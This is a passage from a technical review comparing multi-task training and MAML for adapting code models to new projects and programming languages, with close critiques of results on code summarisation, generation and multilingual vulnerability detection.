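Some recent results favour correcting conflicting gradients. *Deconstructing Multi-Task Active Learning* (2026) studied how to choose which examples to label for several tasks. Replacing the optimiser AdamW with PCGrad raised one selection method's gain from 8.2% to 10.5% and another's from 5.2% to 7.5%, but avoiding examples with conflicting gradients worked worse than ignoring conflict. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) applies PCGrad separately to each module of a language model, arguing that conflicts vary across the network and that correcting the whole network at once is too cautious. But *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) cites earlier studies in listing PCGrad among the methods that can reduce performance.

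A tuned weighted sum is therefore the sensible default, and a correction should be used only if it performs better with the same tuning budget. However, Kurin et al. and Xin et al. tested models on their training tasks, so their results don't show which method transfers better to unseen domains.

### Loss weights and sampling

Developers can set the weights directly or through sampling. If 90% of the training samples are C and 10% are PHP, the expected loss is 0.9 times the C loss plus 0.1 times the PHP loss. Sampling PHP more often has the same average effect as giving it a larger weight, but it also repeats the same PHP functions. Haque and colleagues had about 417,000 examples for each of generation and summarisation, but 20,600 for translation. Sampling the tasks equally over one pass through the larger datasets would show the model every translation example about 20 times, which makes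 memorisation more likely.

Haque and colleagues instead cut every task to about 20,000 examples per epoch. In a model with 3 billion parameters, translation from Java to C# improved from 62.9 to 66.1 on CodeBLEU, which measures similarity to a reference program, but translation from C# to Java fell from 71.2 to 65.6. They suggest that the larger mix had helped translation into Java because its generation and summarisation data contained a lot of Java and no C#. Python summaries also improved, even though the model was trained on far fewer of them per epoch.

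Another option is to learn the weights during training, as Akli and colleagues do. They pass one adjustable number per task through a softmax, so the weights are positive and add up to 1, and train these numbers to reduce the weighted average of the task losses. Putting more weight on tasks with small losses lowers this average, so training moves weight away from tasks with above-average losses. As a result, a hard task can lose influence while it still needs more training.

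IMTL-L, which Kurin and colleagues describe, limits this by minimising eˢL − s for each task, where L is the task's loss and s is learned. For a given L, the best weight eˢ is 1/L, so every weighted loss settles at 1 and none becomes negligible. *AutoScale* (2025) uses fixed weights, chosen from measurements such as gradient conflict and differences in gradient size. This could spare developers some of the trial and error of tuning the weights.

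### Which tasks help each other

No choice of weights can make an unhelpful task useful. Haque and colleagues trained their 3-billion-parameter model on different combinations of tasks, with one run per combination:

| Training tasks | Java generation (% of problems solved) | Java to C# translation (CodeBLEU) | Python summaries (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 32.1 | 62.9 | 29.9 |
| Generation and translation | 36.4 | 73.7 | – |
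| Generation and summarisation | 34.2 | – | 35.8 |
| Summarisation and translation | – | 5.4 | 22.5 |

BLEU measures word overlap with a reference summary. In every column, some pair of tasks did better than all three together. Translation collapsed when paired with summarisation, and tools could parse only about a fifth of the resulting programs. The pairing seems to have caused the failure, because a model trained on translation alone scored about 67, going by the gaps Haque and colleagues report. That score counts against their conclusion that the model needs generation data to produce usable translations. Scarce translation data can't fully explain the failure either, because translation made up the same small share of the data in the successful pairing with generation.

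The effect also varied with the model. After training on all three tasks, the 3-billion-parameter model solved 4 more of the 184 Java problems than it did after training on Java generation alone, which is too small a difference to show a reliable gain. A model half that size solved 12 fewer, and CodeLlama-7B solved 15 fewer.

*A helps B while B hurts A* (Siboni and Rostami, 2026) measured transfer more systematically, though not on code. Siboni and Rostami generated eight kinds of question from a collection of neuroscience papers and ran 751 fine-tuning experiments. They kept the total number of training examples fixed and always tested on a task left out of the training mix. On the main model, the choice of tasks explained 77% of the variation in accuracy, and the number of tasks explained 11%.

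A task could also improve accuracy on another task but lose accuracy when trained alongside it. Training on definitions instead of an average task raised accuracy on multi-step questions by 5.3 points, but adding multi-step questions to the mix lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.9 points. One harmful task could cancel almost all the benefit of the others. Training on all seven tasks raised accuracy on multi-step questions only from 20% to 22%, while a selected mix without the harmful task reached 34%. Similarity to the target task was a poor guide for choosing tasks. If the same holds for code, a team that adds every available language or objective may get a worse detector than one that tests a few combinations first.

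### Shared weights with domain-specific parts

Developers can also reduce conflict by sharing less of the model between tasks. *Recon* identifies the layers where gradients conflict most and gives each task its own copy of them. *MULVULN* (Nguyen, Nepal and colleagues, 2025) keeps one shared detector and adds a small set of extra parameters for each of seven languages.

A new domain has no trained part of its own, just as a new language has no trained vector in MetaTPTrans. A model meant for unseen projects should therefore have a single detection head, or at least a rule for choosing among the existing parts. MulVuln's rule is to compare the code with a learned key for each set of parameters and use the set with the closest key. For an unfamiliar language, that set would have been trained on other code.

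### What multi-task training and MAML optimise

Written side by side, and with the notation used for MAML above, the two methods minimise:

Multi-task training: Σᵢ wᵢ Lᵢ(θ)

MAML: Σᵢ Lᵢ(θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ; Sᵢ); Qᵢ)

Multi-task training evaluates each task's loss at the shared weights, while MAML evaluates it after a gradient step on that task's support set. In the earlier two-task example, MAML reaches the same starting point as multi-task training with the slow task's loss weighted 49 times as heavily as the fast one's.

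Neither formula contains a term for unseen domains, so both methods rely on the new domain resembling the training domains. Multi-task training works if one set of weights suits all the domains. That is plausible when a missing length check is dangerous in every project. But in some projects every caller checks the length before calling a function, so a function that would be vulnerable elsewhere is safe there. A model given only the function can't distinguish these cases, so multi-task training produces a compromise. MAML can do better if a few labels from the new project show which convention applies, although a team can also fine-tune a multi-task model on those labels.

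## Transfer to new projects: the two methods compared

Arakelyan and colleagues tested MAML and multi-task training on the same unfamiliar JavaScript code, using two tasks: writing a function's documentation comment (summarisation) and writing the function from that comment (generation).

The functions came from CodeSearchNet, a public collection of GitHub functions with their documentation. The domains were organisations, repositories and folders, and the team removed any test domain that also appeared in the training data. They also dropped domains with fewer than 96 functions, which left 8 organisations, 15 repositories and 10 folders for testing. In each domain they set aside 32 functions for the test and up to 32 for adaptation, and they repeated the split with five random seeds.

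Most of the experiments used CodeT5, a 700-million-parameter model pre-trained on code. The team also prompted GPT-3.5-turbo and Codex, an older model.

### What a new domain costs

To measure the gap, the team fine-tuned the pre-trained CodeT5 on a few examples from either the test domain or another domain chosen at random. Both cases used the same number of examples, so the difference in scores comes from the domain of the examples.

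| Task | Examples | New organisation | New repository | New folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation (BLEU) | 8 in-domain | 13.14 | 12.68 | 14.39 |
| | 8 random | 4.53 | 4.35 | 3.58 |
| | 32 in-domain | 17.65 | 16.82 | 18.31 |
| | 32 random | 6.27 | 5.79 | 5.02 |
| Generation (CodeBLEU) | 8 in-domain | 14.54 | 16.15 | 14.67 |
| | 8 random | 13.39 | 14.19 | 15.23 |
| | 32 in-domain | 16.43 | 18.62 | 16.13 |
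| | 32 random | 14.44 | 14.67 | 15.15 |

In summarisation, eight examples from the target project helped more than 32 from elsewhere. In generation, the gap between in-domain and random examples was below two points with eight examples, and random examples did slightly better on new folders. Arakelyan and colleagues suspect that generation was too hard for CodeT5 for the origin of the examples to make much difference. Codex was better at generation and had a larger gap, scoring 24 to 26 with in-domain examples in the prompt and about 17 with random ones.

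The choice of metric also makes the gap in code generation look smaller. The team scored the same outputs with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words shared with the reference. On new repositories, CodeT5 scored 14.93 with eight in-domain examples and 9.91 with eight random ones. With 32 examples, the scores were 19.19 and 10.32. None of the metrics involved running the generated code, so it is unclear how much of this gap is a difference in correctness.

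A summarisation score of 4 or 5 BLEU doesn't show how a fully trained summariser performs on a new project, because this CodeT5 had learned the task from eight examples. Projects also word their comments differently, which lowers BLEU. *Low-Resources Project-Specific Code Summarization* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from Flink, a data-processing system whose comments tend to begin "checks whether". A general model wrote "returns true if" instead, which means much the same but scores lower. In-domain examples therefore help partly because the model learns the project's house style from them.

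### Neither method closed the gap

Arakelyan and colleagues then trained CodeT5 in three ways before any adaptation:

- Multi-task training pooled the functions from all training domains. For generation, the team ran 150,000 steps on 80% of the training data and used the remaining 20% to pick the best version. For summarisation, they took a version that CodeT5's developers had already fine-tuned on CodeSearchNet.
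- Dual-objective training used both tasks at once, with an instruction at the start of each input that told the model whether to summarise or generate.
- MAML treated each domain as a task and ran for 10,000 steps.

Without adaptation, all three did worse on new domains than models fine-tuned on a few suitable examples.

The multi-task arm pooled many projects and minimised one loss, with no separate heads or domain weights, which most developers would call ordinary fine-tuning. The experiment therefore can't show whether multi-task training across domains beats ordinary training. It does show that a handful of examples from a new project can improve how a model already trained on code from thousands of organisations performs on that project.

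### Retrieving similar examples

The most successful method added a second round of fine-tuning to the multi-task model, without labels from the new domain:

1. Compute an embedding for each of the 32 test functions with the pre-trained CodeT5.
2. For each one, find the 4, 8 or 32 most similar examples in the training data, by cosine similarity.
3. Merge the results and remove duplicates, which leaves at most 128, 256 or 1,024 examples.
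4. Fine-tune the multi-task model on them.

In summarisation, retrieving 4 or 8 examples per test function matched or beat fine-tuning the same multi-task model on eight labelled examples from the test domain. In generation, retrieval sometimes beat fine-tuning on 32 in-domain examples. Retrieving more examples did not help. On new organisations, summarisation scored about 23.5 BLEU with 4 or 8 retrieved examples per function and 19.7 with 32, calculated from the reported differences. The gains from adding in-domain examples did not level off, so a project with many documented functions should probably fine-tune on its own examples.

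The model had already been trained on most of the retrieved examples, because they came from the training data, and multi-task training had used at least 80% of that data. Retrieval mainly gives the relevant examples more weight just before the test. Training the model to do well on average across all projects had not made full use of them.

A further experiment suggests that the examples' similarity to the test functions matters more than the extra training. The team fine-tuned the multi-task model on 1,024 training examples chosen for being diverse and representative rather than for similarity. They also trained a single model on the pooled similar examples for all test domains. For the eight organisations, that pool held at most 8 × 128 = 1,024 examples, so the two sets were about the same size. The table gives BLEU for summarisation and CodeBLEU for generation. The first two rows use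 four retrieved examples per test function.

| Examples used for fine-tuning | Summarisation: organisation | Repository | Folder | Generation: organisation | Repository | Folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar, one model per domain | 23.48 | 23.06 | 19.12 | 29.65 | 29.42 | 28.13 |
| Similar, one model for all domains | 18.74 | 18.59 | 18.06 | 29.46 | 29.41 | 26.60 |
| Diverse | 10.84 | 12.03 | 10.06 | 24.25 | 25.06 | 24.17 |

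Sharing one model between all the new domains lowered summarisation scores by up to 4.7 BLEU. In generation, scores fell by almost nothing with the smaller retrieved sets, except on folders, but by 2.9 to 4.0 points with 32 examples per function. Arakelyan and colleagues infer that there is little or no negative transfer between domains in generation, which fits only the results for the smaller sets.

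Projects' documentation styles may explain the difference between the tasks. Two projects can describe the same kind of function in different words, so a shared summariser has to compromise between the two wordings.

Retrieving similar training examples for the prompt also helped Codex, but the examples had to be selected separately for each test function. Drawing them from a pool for the whole domain lowered its scores by 6 to 9 points.

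### Near duplicates and a second dataset

Some of the retrieved examples were near duplicates of test items. Arakelyan and colleagues print sample outputs in which these duplicates allowed the fine-tuned model to produce text extremely close to the reference answer. They don't report how common this was, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain without the duplicates.

The result still has value, because developers often copy code between projects and a tool that exploits this is useful. But the scores probably overestimate performance on a private codebase with unusual functions. Duplicates also make the comparison with in-domain examples less fair, because a project's eight labelled functions may include nothing as close to the test functions.

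The team's second dataset, The Vault, was a harder test. It also contains code from GitHub, but its builders had removed comments inside functions and kept longer documentation. The team reprocessed it to resemble CodeSearchNet and used it to test models trained on CodeSearchNet. Again, no training method without adaptation performed nearly as well as few-shot adaptation, and retrieval helped less than it had on the first dataset.

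Arakelyan and colleagues attribute this to small differences in data collection that their processing missed. Having fewer near duplicates across the two datasets could have the same effect. Either way, a team whose code looks different from the public corpus should expect retrieval to work less well than it did on CodeSearchNet.

Retrieval also requires the inputs in advance. This is easy for summarisation, because a project's undocumented functions already exist, but for generation the team would need descriptions of code that nobody has written yet.

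### Was the comparison fair to MAML?

For generation, the researchers trained MAML for only 10,000 steps, compared with 150,000 for the multi-task model. Each MAML step involves several gradient computations, so the step counts exaggerate the difference in training, but they may still have stopped MAML too early. They also used MAML's last checkpoint, whereas they picked the best one for the multi-task model.

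MAML also had less varied data, because it could train only on the few domains with at least 96 functions, while the multi-task model could learn from small projects too. A fair test would train a multi-task model on the same large domains as MAML, with the same amount of computation.

Finally, the zero-shot test measures performance before adaptation, which MAML doesn't train for.

All three problems put MAML at a disadvantage, so the study is weak evidence that MAML is the worse method. The finding that multi-task training left a gap is more secure, because it did so despite having the larger budget and the broader data. Still, the test was small, with 256 functions (32 from each of eight organisations), all in one language. Differences of a point or so between methods could easily be noise.

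### MAML with projects as tasks

A better test of MAML measures performance after adaptation. Xie and colleagues did this for summarisation on nine Java projects from Apache, Google and Spring. They trained a Transformer on a large general dataset that excluded the nine projects, then froze nearly all of the model and trained only a prefix, a short series of vectors that the model processes alongside the code at each layer.

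The team used MAML to find good starting values for the prefix. For each target project, they picked as training tasks the three of the other eight projects most similar to it in code and wording. They then fine-tuned the prefix on 10 or 100 labelled examples from the target.

| Method | BLEU with 10 examples | BLEU with 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix tuning without MAML | 6.38 | 7.78 |
| Prefix tuning with MAML | 7.03 | 9.10 |

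The general Transformer scored 4.77 on these projects without adaptation. Ordinary prefix tuning therefore accounts for about 70% of the total improvement in both settings, and the MAML stage for about 30%.

Even that 30% may not be due to MAML. The version without MAML was not trained on the three source projects at all, so the comparison changes both the method and the data. Joint training on the same three projects would separate the two effects, but Xie and colleagues did not test it. Some source projects may also have come from the target's own organisation. For example, a model for Spring Boot could be trained on Spring Framework and Spring Security, which is a milder shift than moving to a project from an unknown organisation.

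The gains also varied by project. With 100 examples, the MAML stage added 4.7 points on Guava and 3.1 on Spring Boot, and these two projects account for about two thirds of the average gain. On Spring Framework, ExoPlayer and Dagger, the effect was between −0.14 and +0.12. MTL-ABS, an earlier meta-learning method for text that trains small inserted layers instead of a prefix, averaged 4.98 with 10 examples and 6.45 with 100. Prefix tuning without meta-learning scored higher in both settings, so which parameters are adapted seems to have mattered at least as much as whether meta-learning is used.

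Xie and colleagues also looked at what the model learned. With ten examples, the changes were mostly in very common words, which fits the idea that the model picks up a project's style first. With 100 examples, rarer words changed as well, and the summaries began to use the project's own technical terms. Even with ten examples, though, human raters found the summaries more relevant than those of the unadapted Transformer (3.44 against 2.75 on average), so the gain was not purely stylistic.

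Many projects can't supply 100 examples. In a sample of 300 projects from the same three organisations, 96 had fewer than 100 documented public methods and 27 had fewer than ten.

### Later evidence

More recent studies confirm that local data helps, but they don't repeat the comparison between MAML and multi-task training. *Why Personalizing Deep Learning-Based Code Completion Tools Matters* (2025) comes closest to testing the multi-task half. The researchers trained T5 models on more than 2,000 open-source projects, leaving out all code from two organisations, then fine-tuned the models on code from one of those organisations or from a single developer.

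Both kinds of data improved code completion, and the organisation's code helped more. Code Llama, a model with 7 billion parameters, also improved. Models fine-tuned on an organisation's code performed as well as unadapted models about ten times their size. Broad training on many projects had again left room for improvement, this time on a different task and with a larger model.

Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't always help much, however. In *CodeS+*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several fine-tuning methods meant to reduce the effects of distribution shift on pre-trained code models and found only limited benefits.

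A new project changes several things at once. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested some of them separately in *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts*, using five fine-tuned models, including CodeBERT and CodeT5. When the test programs came from different programmers, accuracy in classifying code changed by between −0.4 and +1.2 percentage points. When the team altered the tokens in Python code without changing what it did, mean reciprocal rank in code search fell by 30 to 41 points. The tasks differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but unfamiliar vocabulary seems to reduce performance more than unfamiliar programmers do.

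The same team tried to repair the damage with Replay, which adds the loss on a stored sample of old data to the loss on new data. This is multi-task training with the old data and the new domain as its two tasks. They also built a guided version that estimates which groups of new examples are hard, and it scored higher than plain Replay on code search with all five models. But the guided version puts more of the hard examples in the training set and more of the easy ones in the evaluation set, so its scores could rise even if the model were no better.

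## Transfer to other programming languages

A team that moves a code model to a new programming language may have thousands of labelled examples in that language, a handful, or none. Researchers call all three cases cross-language transfer. Most of the gains they report come from tests with plenty of labelled data in the target language, which is the easiest case and the one where the team could also train a separate model.

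### Meta-learning for code search

Chai and colleagues designed CDCS for languages with little public training data. They tested it on SQL, the language of database queries, and on Solidity, which programmers use for smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). Training has three stages:

1. Pre-train a network with CodeBERT's architecture on about 870,000 Python and Java functions and their comments, by hiding tokens and having the network fill them in.
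2. Run MAML on 1.7 million labelled Python and Java pairs. Each pair consists of a description and a function, and the label tells whether they match.
3. Fine-tune on labelled pairs in the target language.

In the test, each model ranked 1,000 snippets for each of 1,000 queries. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the CodeBERT-style network and a version built on GPT-2. All the models were fine-tuned on the target language at the end.

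| Training before the target language | SQL | Solidity | SQL (GPT-2) | Solidity (GPT-2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 0.769 | 0.580 | 0.620 | 0.608 |
| Python and Java, stage 1 only | 0.782 | 0.644 | 0.590 | 0.606 |
| Python and Java, stages 1 and 2 (CDCS) | 0.837 | 0.734 | 0.646 | 0.661 |

With the CodeBERT-style network, CDCS ranked the right Solidity snippet first for 65.8% of queries, compared with 53.2% for the model that skipped stage 2. Stage 3 used 14,000 SQL examples and 56,976 Solidity examples, so these are not few-shot results. Chai and colleagues also tried smaller target sets, and CDCS's advantage grew when those sets had fewer than about 500 examples.

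It is doubtful that MAML accounts for the gain. As Chai and colleagues describe it, the baseline goes directly from pre-training to the target language, so it never trains on the 1.7 million labelled pairs. CDCS therefore has both the MAML updates and much more supervision. A control model fine-tuned on the same pairs without MAML would separate their effects, but the experiments don't include one.

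The other results also fit the extra-supervision explanation. With GPT-2, pre-training on Python and Java was no better than pre-training on English text, so the gain appeared only after training on labelled pairs. Extra supervision would also explain the larger advantage on small target sets, since a baseline with 300 SQL examples has to learn from them what a match between text and code looks like, while CDCS has already learned this from Python and Java.

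Chai and colleagues built the MAML tasks from random batches of the two source languages, which gave the model little practice in moving from one language to another. They acknowledge that the link between random batches and cross-language search still needs an explanation, and report that meta-learning took about 50% more training time than the baselines. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same pairs would probably give much of the gain for less computation.

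### Meta-learning for code generation

In *Improving domain-specific neural code generation with few-shot meta-learning*, Yang, Keung and colleagues (2024) tried to make the tasks more varied. Their method, MetaCoder, uses CodeBERT to turn code-generation examples from a widely used language into embeddings, then clusters them with k-means. It draws MAML's tasks from these clusters instead of from random batches. The team reports better results than its baselines on Solidity and on Bash, a language for command-line scripts. They also give Clojure as an example of a language with little data, but did not test on it.

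Clustering partly answers the objection to CDCS, because the differences between tasks are no longer just random. For example, one group might contain string handling and another file access. But the training tasks still come from the source language, so the model is trained to adapt to new topics, not new languages. It is an open question whether learning to adapt to new topics helps the model adapt to a new language.

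### Weights generated for each language

The MetaTPTrans model of Pian and colleagues computes some of its weight matrices from a vector P that represents the input's programming language, using the formula W = M′ diag(P) M. For a 1,024 × 1,024 weight matrix W and a language vector of length 2,048, M and M′ together have about 4.2 million parameters. A plain linear layer that produced every entry of W from the same vector would need more than 2 billion.

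Pian and colleagues built several versions of their model, including one that generates the weights for processing the code's tokens and another that generates the weights for processing paths through its syntax tree. They compared both with TPTrans, the same network with ordinary weights, on two tasks: predicting a function's name from its body and filling in a missing token.

| Task | Model | Python | Ruby | JavaScript | Go |
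|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function names (F1) | TPTrans, one model per language | 36.45 | 30.52 | 31.14 | 53.39 |
| | TPTrans, one shared model | 37.01 | 35.55 | 32.33 | 54.16 |
| | MetaTPTrans, path weights | 37.94 | 36.76 | 35.50 | 56.45 |
| Missing token (% correct) | TPTrans, one model per language | 63.71 | 64.42 | 64.67 | 57.15 |
| | TPTrans, one shared model | 69.81 | 72.14 | 67.45 | 60.45 |
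| | MetaTPTrans, token weights | 77.13 | 78.05 | 73.52 | 67.47 |

Joint training alone improved the scores in every column of the table. On both tasks, the gain was largest for Ruby, which had about 49,000 training functions in the full dataset, compared with 412,000 for Python. Generated weights then added 0.9 to 3.2 points on function names and 5.9 to 7.3 on missing tokens. Extra capacity is unlikely to explain these further gains, because the MetaTPTrans versions in the table have only about 5% and 8% more parameters than TPTrans.

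These results are good, but all four test languages were in the training data. The model needs a language label, which is rarely a problem in practice because the file extension usually identifies the language.

### Adding languages to a vulnerability detector

Yusuf and Jiang (2024), in *Your Instructions Are Not Always Helpful*, tested joint training on real vulnerabilities in C, PHP and Python. They fine-tuned CodeLlama-7B on 2,750 examples per language and tested it on 250 per language. In some runs, each example began with an English instruction describing the task.

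Adding languages to the training data lowered F1 for models without instructions but raised it for models with them. With instructions, F1 on C code rose from 0.156 when the model was trained on C alone to 0.194 with PHP added, 0.283 with Python added and 0.411 with both. Models without instructions still scored higher in general. Naming the programming language in the instruction lowered F1, to between 0.045 and 0.081 on C.

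All of these scores are low. About 52% of the test functions were vulnerable, so a detector that flags everything would get an F1 of 0.68. One that flags functions at random would score about 0.156 if it flagged 9% of them and 0.411 if it flagged 34%. The models trained on more languages may simply have flagged a larger share of the functions.

Yusuf and Jiang also found only a small gap between testing on the training language and testing on a different one. This is more likely a floor effect than a sign that detection transfers well, because a detector that barely works on its own language can't get much worse on another. In their pilot experiment, which trained and tested on all three languages, CodeLlama was the best of six models with an accuracy of 53.5%, while flagging everything would have given 52%.

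Other researchers found the same vulnerability database, CVEfixes, just as hard. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Early Comparative Evaluation of Transformer Models for Multilingual Software Vulnerability Detection*, trained BERT, RoBERTa and CodeBERT on balanced samples from one language at a time. Accuracy was 52–55% on Python, JavaScript and PHP, and over 72% on HTML, but they had only 285 samples for HTML.

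### One detector for six languages

Zhang, Le and Babar (2024), in *MVD*, used the tools behind CVEfixes to collect more than 11,000 vulnerable functions and far more safe ones in six languages (C/C++, Python, Java, C#, JavaScript and TypeScript). Their detector, MVD, is a CodeBERT model trained on all six together. It has one output for safe code and a separate "vulnerable" output for each language, and at test time it adds up the vulnerable outputs.

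The team compared MVD with LineVul, a detector that fine-tunes CodeBERT on a single language, and with a plain joint model that has only two outputs, safe and vulnerable. The table gives PR-AUC, with the share of vulnerable functions as the baseline because a random ranking would score about that.

| Test language | Share vulnerable | LineVul, same language | LineVul, best other language | Plain joint model | MVD |
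|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.067 | 0.882 | 0.136 | 0.875 | 0.888 |
| C/C++ | 0.051 | 0.253 | 0.120 | 0.299 | 0.342 |
| Java | 0.069 | 0.322 | 0.191 | 0.363 | 0.420 |
| C# | 0.206 | 0.743 | 0.364 | 0.695 | 0.735 |
| JavaScript | 0.095 | 0.559 | 0.203 | 0.491 | 0.535 |
| TypeScript | 0.079 | 0.133 | 0.280 | 0.266 | 0.307 |
| Average | | 0.482 | 0.216 | 0.498 | 0.538 |

Zhang and colleagues say that MVD outperforms single-language LineVul detectors by 83.7% to 193.6%. That comparison averages each LineVul detector's results over all six languages, five of which it never trained on, so it mostly measures how badly these detectors do on unseen languages. Compared with detectors trained on the test language, MVD was clearly better on C/C++, Java and TypeScript, about equal on Python and C#, and slightly worse on JavaScript.

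The paper gives the average for six separate detectors as 0.501 rather than 0.482. The higher figure matches an average that uses the JavaScript detector for TypeScript code, where it scored higher than the TypeScript detector. Plain joint training did about as well overall as separate detectors by either figure. It improved results for C/C++, Java and TypeScript but worsened them for JavaScript and C#, and these losses look like negative transfer.

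The separate outputs raised the average from 0.498 to 0.538. They may help because each language gets its own boundary between safe and vulnerable code while the encoder stays shared. MVD's special loss function for rare classes made almost no difference, since ordinary cross-entropy reached 0.535. Freezing CodeBERT and training only the outputs lowered the average to 0.243.

Another experiment in the paper casts doubt on the size of MVD's advantage. When MVD was trained without TypeScript, which makes up only about 1% of the functions, its average on the other five languages was 0.534, compared with 0.584 for the full model and 0.552 for separate detectors. Removing 151 vulnerable TypeScript functions seems unlikely to worsen detection in five other languages by that much. Variation between training runs is a more likely cause, and it could also account for much of MVD's lead.

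### Adding a language later

A team may want to add a language after training, when it no longer has the original data. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained six versions of MVD, each without one of the languages, and then continued training on the missing one. An extra loss term penalised the model for changing its old outputs:

L = L(new language) + Σᵢ (zᵢ − pᵢ)²

Here zᵢ is the updated model's output for original class i, and pᵢ is the probability the old model assigned to that class.

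| Added language | LineVul, trained on it alone | MVD, language added later | MVD, all six from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.882 | 0.892 | 0.888 |
| C/C++ | 0.253 | 0.324 | 0.342 |
| Java | 0.322 | 0.340 | 0.420 |
| JavaScript | 0.559 | 0.436 | 0.535 |
| C# | 0.743 | 0.708 | 0.735 |
| TypeScript | 0.123 | 0.153 | 0.307 |

Adding a language later beat training on it alone in four of the six cases, but did much worse on JavaScript. The effect on the original languages was mixed. After Java was added, the score on Python fell from 0.890 to 0.806, while TypeScript's rose from 0.165 to 0.286. The TypeScript figures are very noisy because a tenth of the data contains only about 15 vulnerable functions.

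This experiment measures how well the model learns a new language from that language's full training set, which for C/C++ contains about 5,000 vulnerable functions. Each of the six starting models had trained on five of the six languages, so they would have been ideal for a zero-shot test on the language left out. However, the paper gives no scores for that language before its data was added.

### Shared and language-specific parameters

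In MulVuln, from Nguyen and colleagues, the extra parameters for each language are a block of five vectors, which the model places in front of the code's own tokens. The shared part is the encoder of CodeT5. The dataset has 20,165 functions in C, C++, C#, Go, Java, JavaScript and Python, and about half are vulnerable. From that proportion and the published precision and recall, one can work out roughly how often each detector flagged safe code:

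| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 | Approximate false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 100% | 51.03% | 67.57% | 97% |
| CodeT5 | 93.42% | 55.19% | 69.39% | 77% |
| CodeT5+ | 95.29% | 56.26% | 70.75% | 75% |
| MulVuln | 96.96% | 57.51% | 72.20% | 72% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 67.22% | 74.54% | 70.69% | 23% |

MulVuln has the highest F1, but it flags almost three quarters of the safe functions. CodeBERT flags nearly everything, yet its F1 is less than five points lower. GPT-4o, a 2024 model that was not fine-tuned on this data, comes within 1.5 points of MulVuln with less than a third as many false alarms. It misses far more flaws, and its pre-training data may have included some of these public fixes, but most teams would find its alarms more useful.

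*Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities* (2025), which prepared MulVuln's data split, included dummy classifiers as baselines to catch this kind of problem. Nguyen and colleagues' comparison has no such baseline.

The ablations suggest that the language-specific vectors have a small effect that depends on the settings. They added 2.8 points of F1 to CodeT5 but only about half a point to CodeT5+, a newer version. With blocks of one or nine vectors instead of five, MulVuln scored 69.64% and 69.24%, about the same as CodeT5 without the vectors. Giving each language two or three blocks also lowered the score.

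Nguyen and colleagues trained MulVuln on all seven languages, without holding any out for testing. Like MVD and MetaTPTrans, MulVuln shows how well one model can handle several languages it was trained on, which is useful for a company with a mixed codebase. The results provide very little evidence of how the model would perform on a new language such as Rust.

### Languages missing from training

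Direct tests on unseen languages are less common. *A systematic literature Review for Transformer-based Software Vulnerability detection* (2026), which covers 80 studies from 2021 to 2025, lists generalisation across programming languages among the field's unsolved technical problems. An early attempt, *Software Vulnerability Prediction Knowledge Transferring Between Programming Languages* (2023), trained a convolutional network on C and modified it to detect the same vulnerabilities in Java. The Java samples came from SARD, a collection of artificial test programs, so the result is weak evidence of performance on real projects.

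The LineVul scores above are a harsher test of transfer. On Python code, the detector trained on Python scored 0.882, while the best detector trained on another language scored 0.136. A random ranking would score about 0.07. Some of the gap between the detectors could come from an unusually easy Python test set. Zhang and colleagues describe no step to keep functions from the same project in the same data split, so near copies of training functions may be in the test set. Still, the same pattern holds for every language except TypeScript.

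Fine-tuning on more source-language data can increase false positives in the target language. *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection* fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on artificial C and C++ programs and tested it on Java. Before fine-tuning, the model flagged 76.3% of the safe Java samples as vulnerable. After training on about 3,100 examples it flagged 86.6%, and after training on the full set of about 70,700 it flagged all of them. F1 stayed between 0.637 and 0.688 throughout, close to the 0.68 that comes from flagging every sample.

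To check whether the model was reacting to memorised C function names and idioms, the researchers gave the version trained on 3,100 examples the same Java code as a syntax tree, without retraining it. The false-alarm rate fell from 86.6% to 58.3%, and was similar on Python (55.4%). Recall fell too, so part of the drop may come from the model raising fewer alarms overall on unfamiliar input. Training on syntax trees from the start didn't help. Those models flagged at least 97% of the safe samples, perhaps because they had found new shortcuts in the trees.

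Gajjar (2026), in *Verify Before You Fix*, reports much better zero-shot results. The detector converts Java, Python and C++ into a common syntax tree with 47 types of node. A graph network reads the tree, a small language model reads the source text, and the detector combines the two. The table shows the averages over all six pairings of a training language with a different test language:

| Detector | F1 | Accuracy |
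|---|---|---|
| Common syntax tree only | 0.543 | 58.3% |
| Source text only | 0.698 | 73.0% |
| Both | 0.763 | 78.5% |

The test set is balanced, so an accuracy of 78.5% is well above chance. Accuracy within a single language was about 90% to 92%, so changing languages lowered it by about 12 points. The text model alone did far better than the common tree alone, although Gajjar calls the tree the main reason for the transfer. Replacing the common tree with language-specific ones cut cross-language F1 by 23%, so the tree's format does matter when a detector uses one.

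The data may also have made transfer easier. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about 20% of the samples, which Gajjar used to balance the coverage of injection, path traversal and unsafe deserialisation across the languages. These flaws occur in all three languages, and code written by the same two models probably looks more alike across languages than code from real projects. A test on the real samples alone would show how much this matters.

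### Which flaws languages share

Some security flaws look much the same in any programming language. In an SQL injection, a program takes text from a user, pastes it into a database query and runs the query. The functions that read the input and run the query have different names in PHP, Java and Python, but the data flows between them in the same way. Command injection and path traversal, where an attacker uses a file name to reach files outside the intended folder, follow a similar pattern. A detector that has learned to track this flow in one language only has to learn the new function names to find these flaws in another.

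Memory errors, by contrast, depend on the language. A C program can write past the end of an array (an out-of-bounds write) or use memory after releasing it (a use-after-free error), because the language does not check for either. Java and Python check array positions while the program runs and free memory only when nothing refers to it. These errors are therefore almost impossible in ordinary Java or Python code, although they can occur in C libraries that the code calls.

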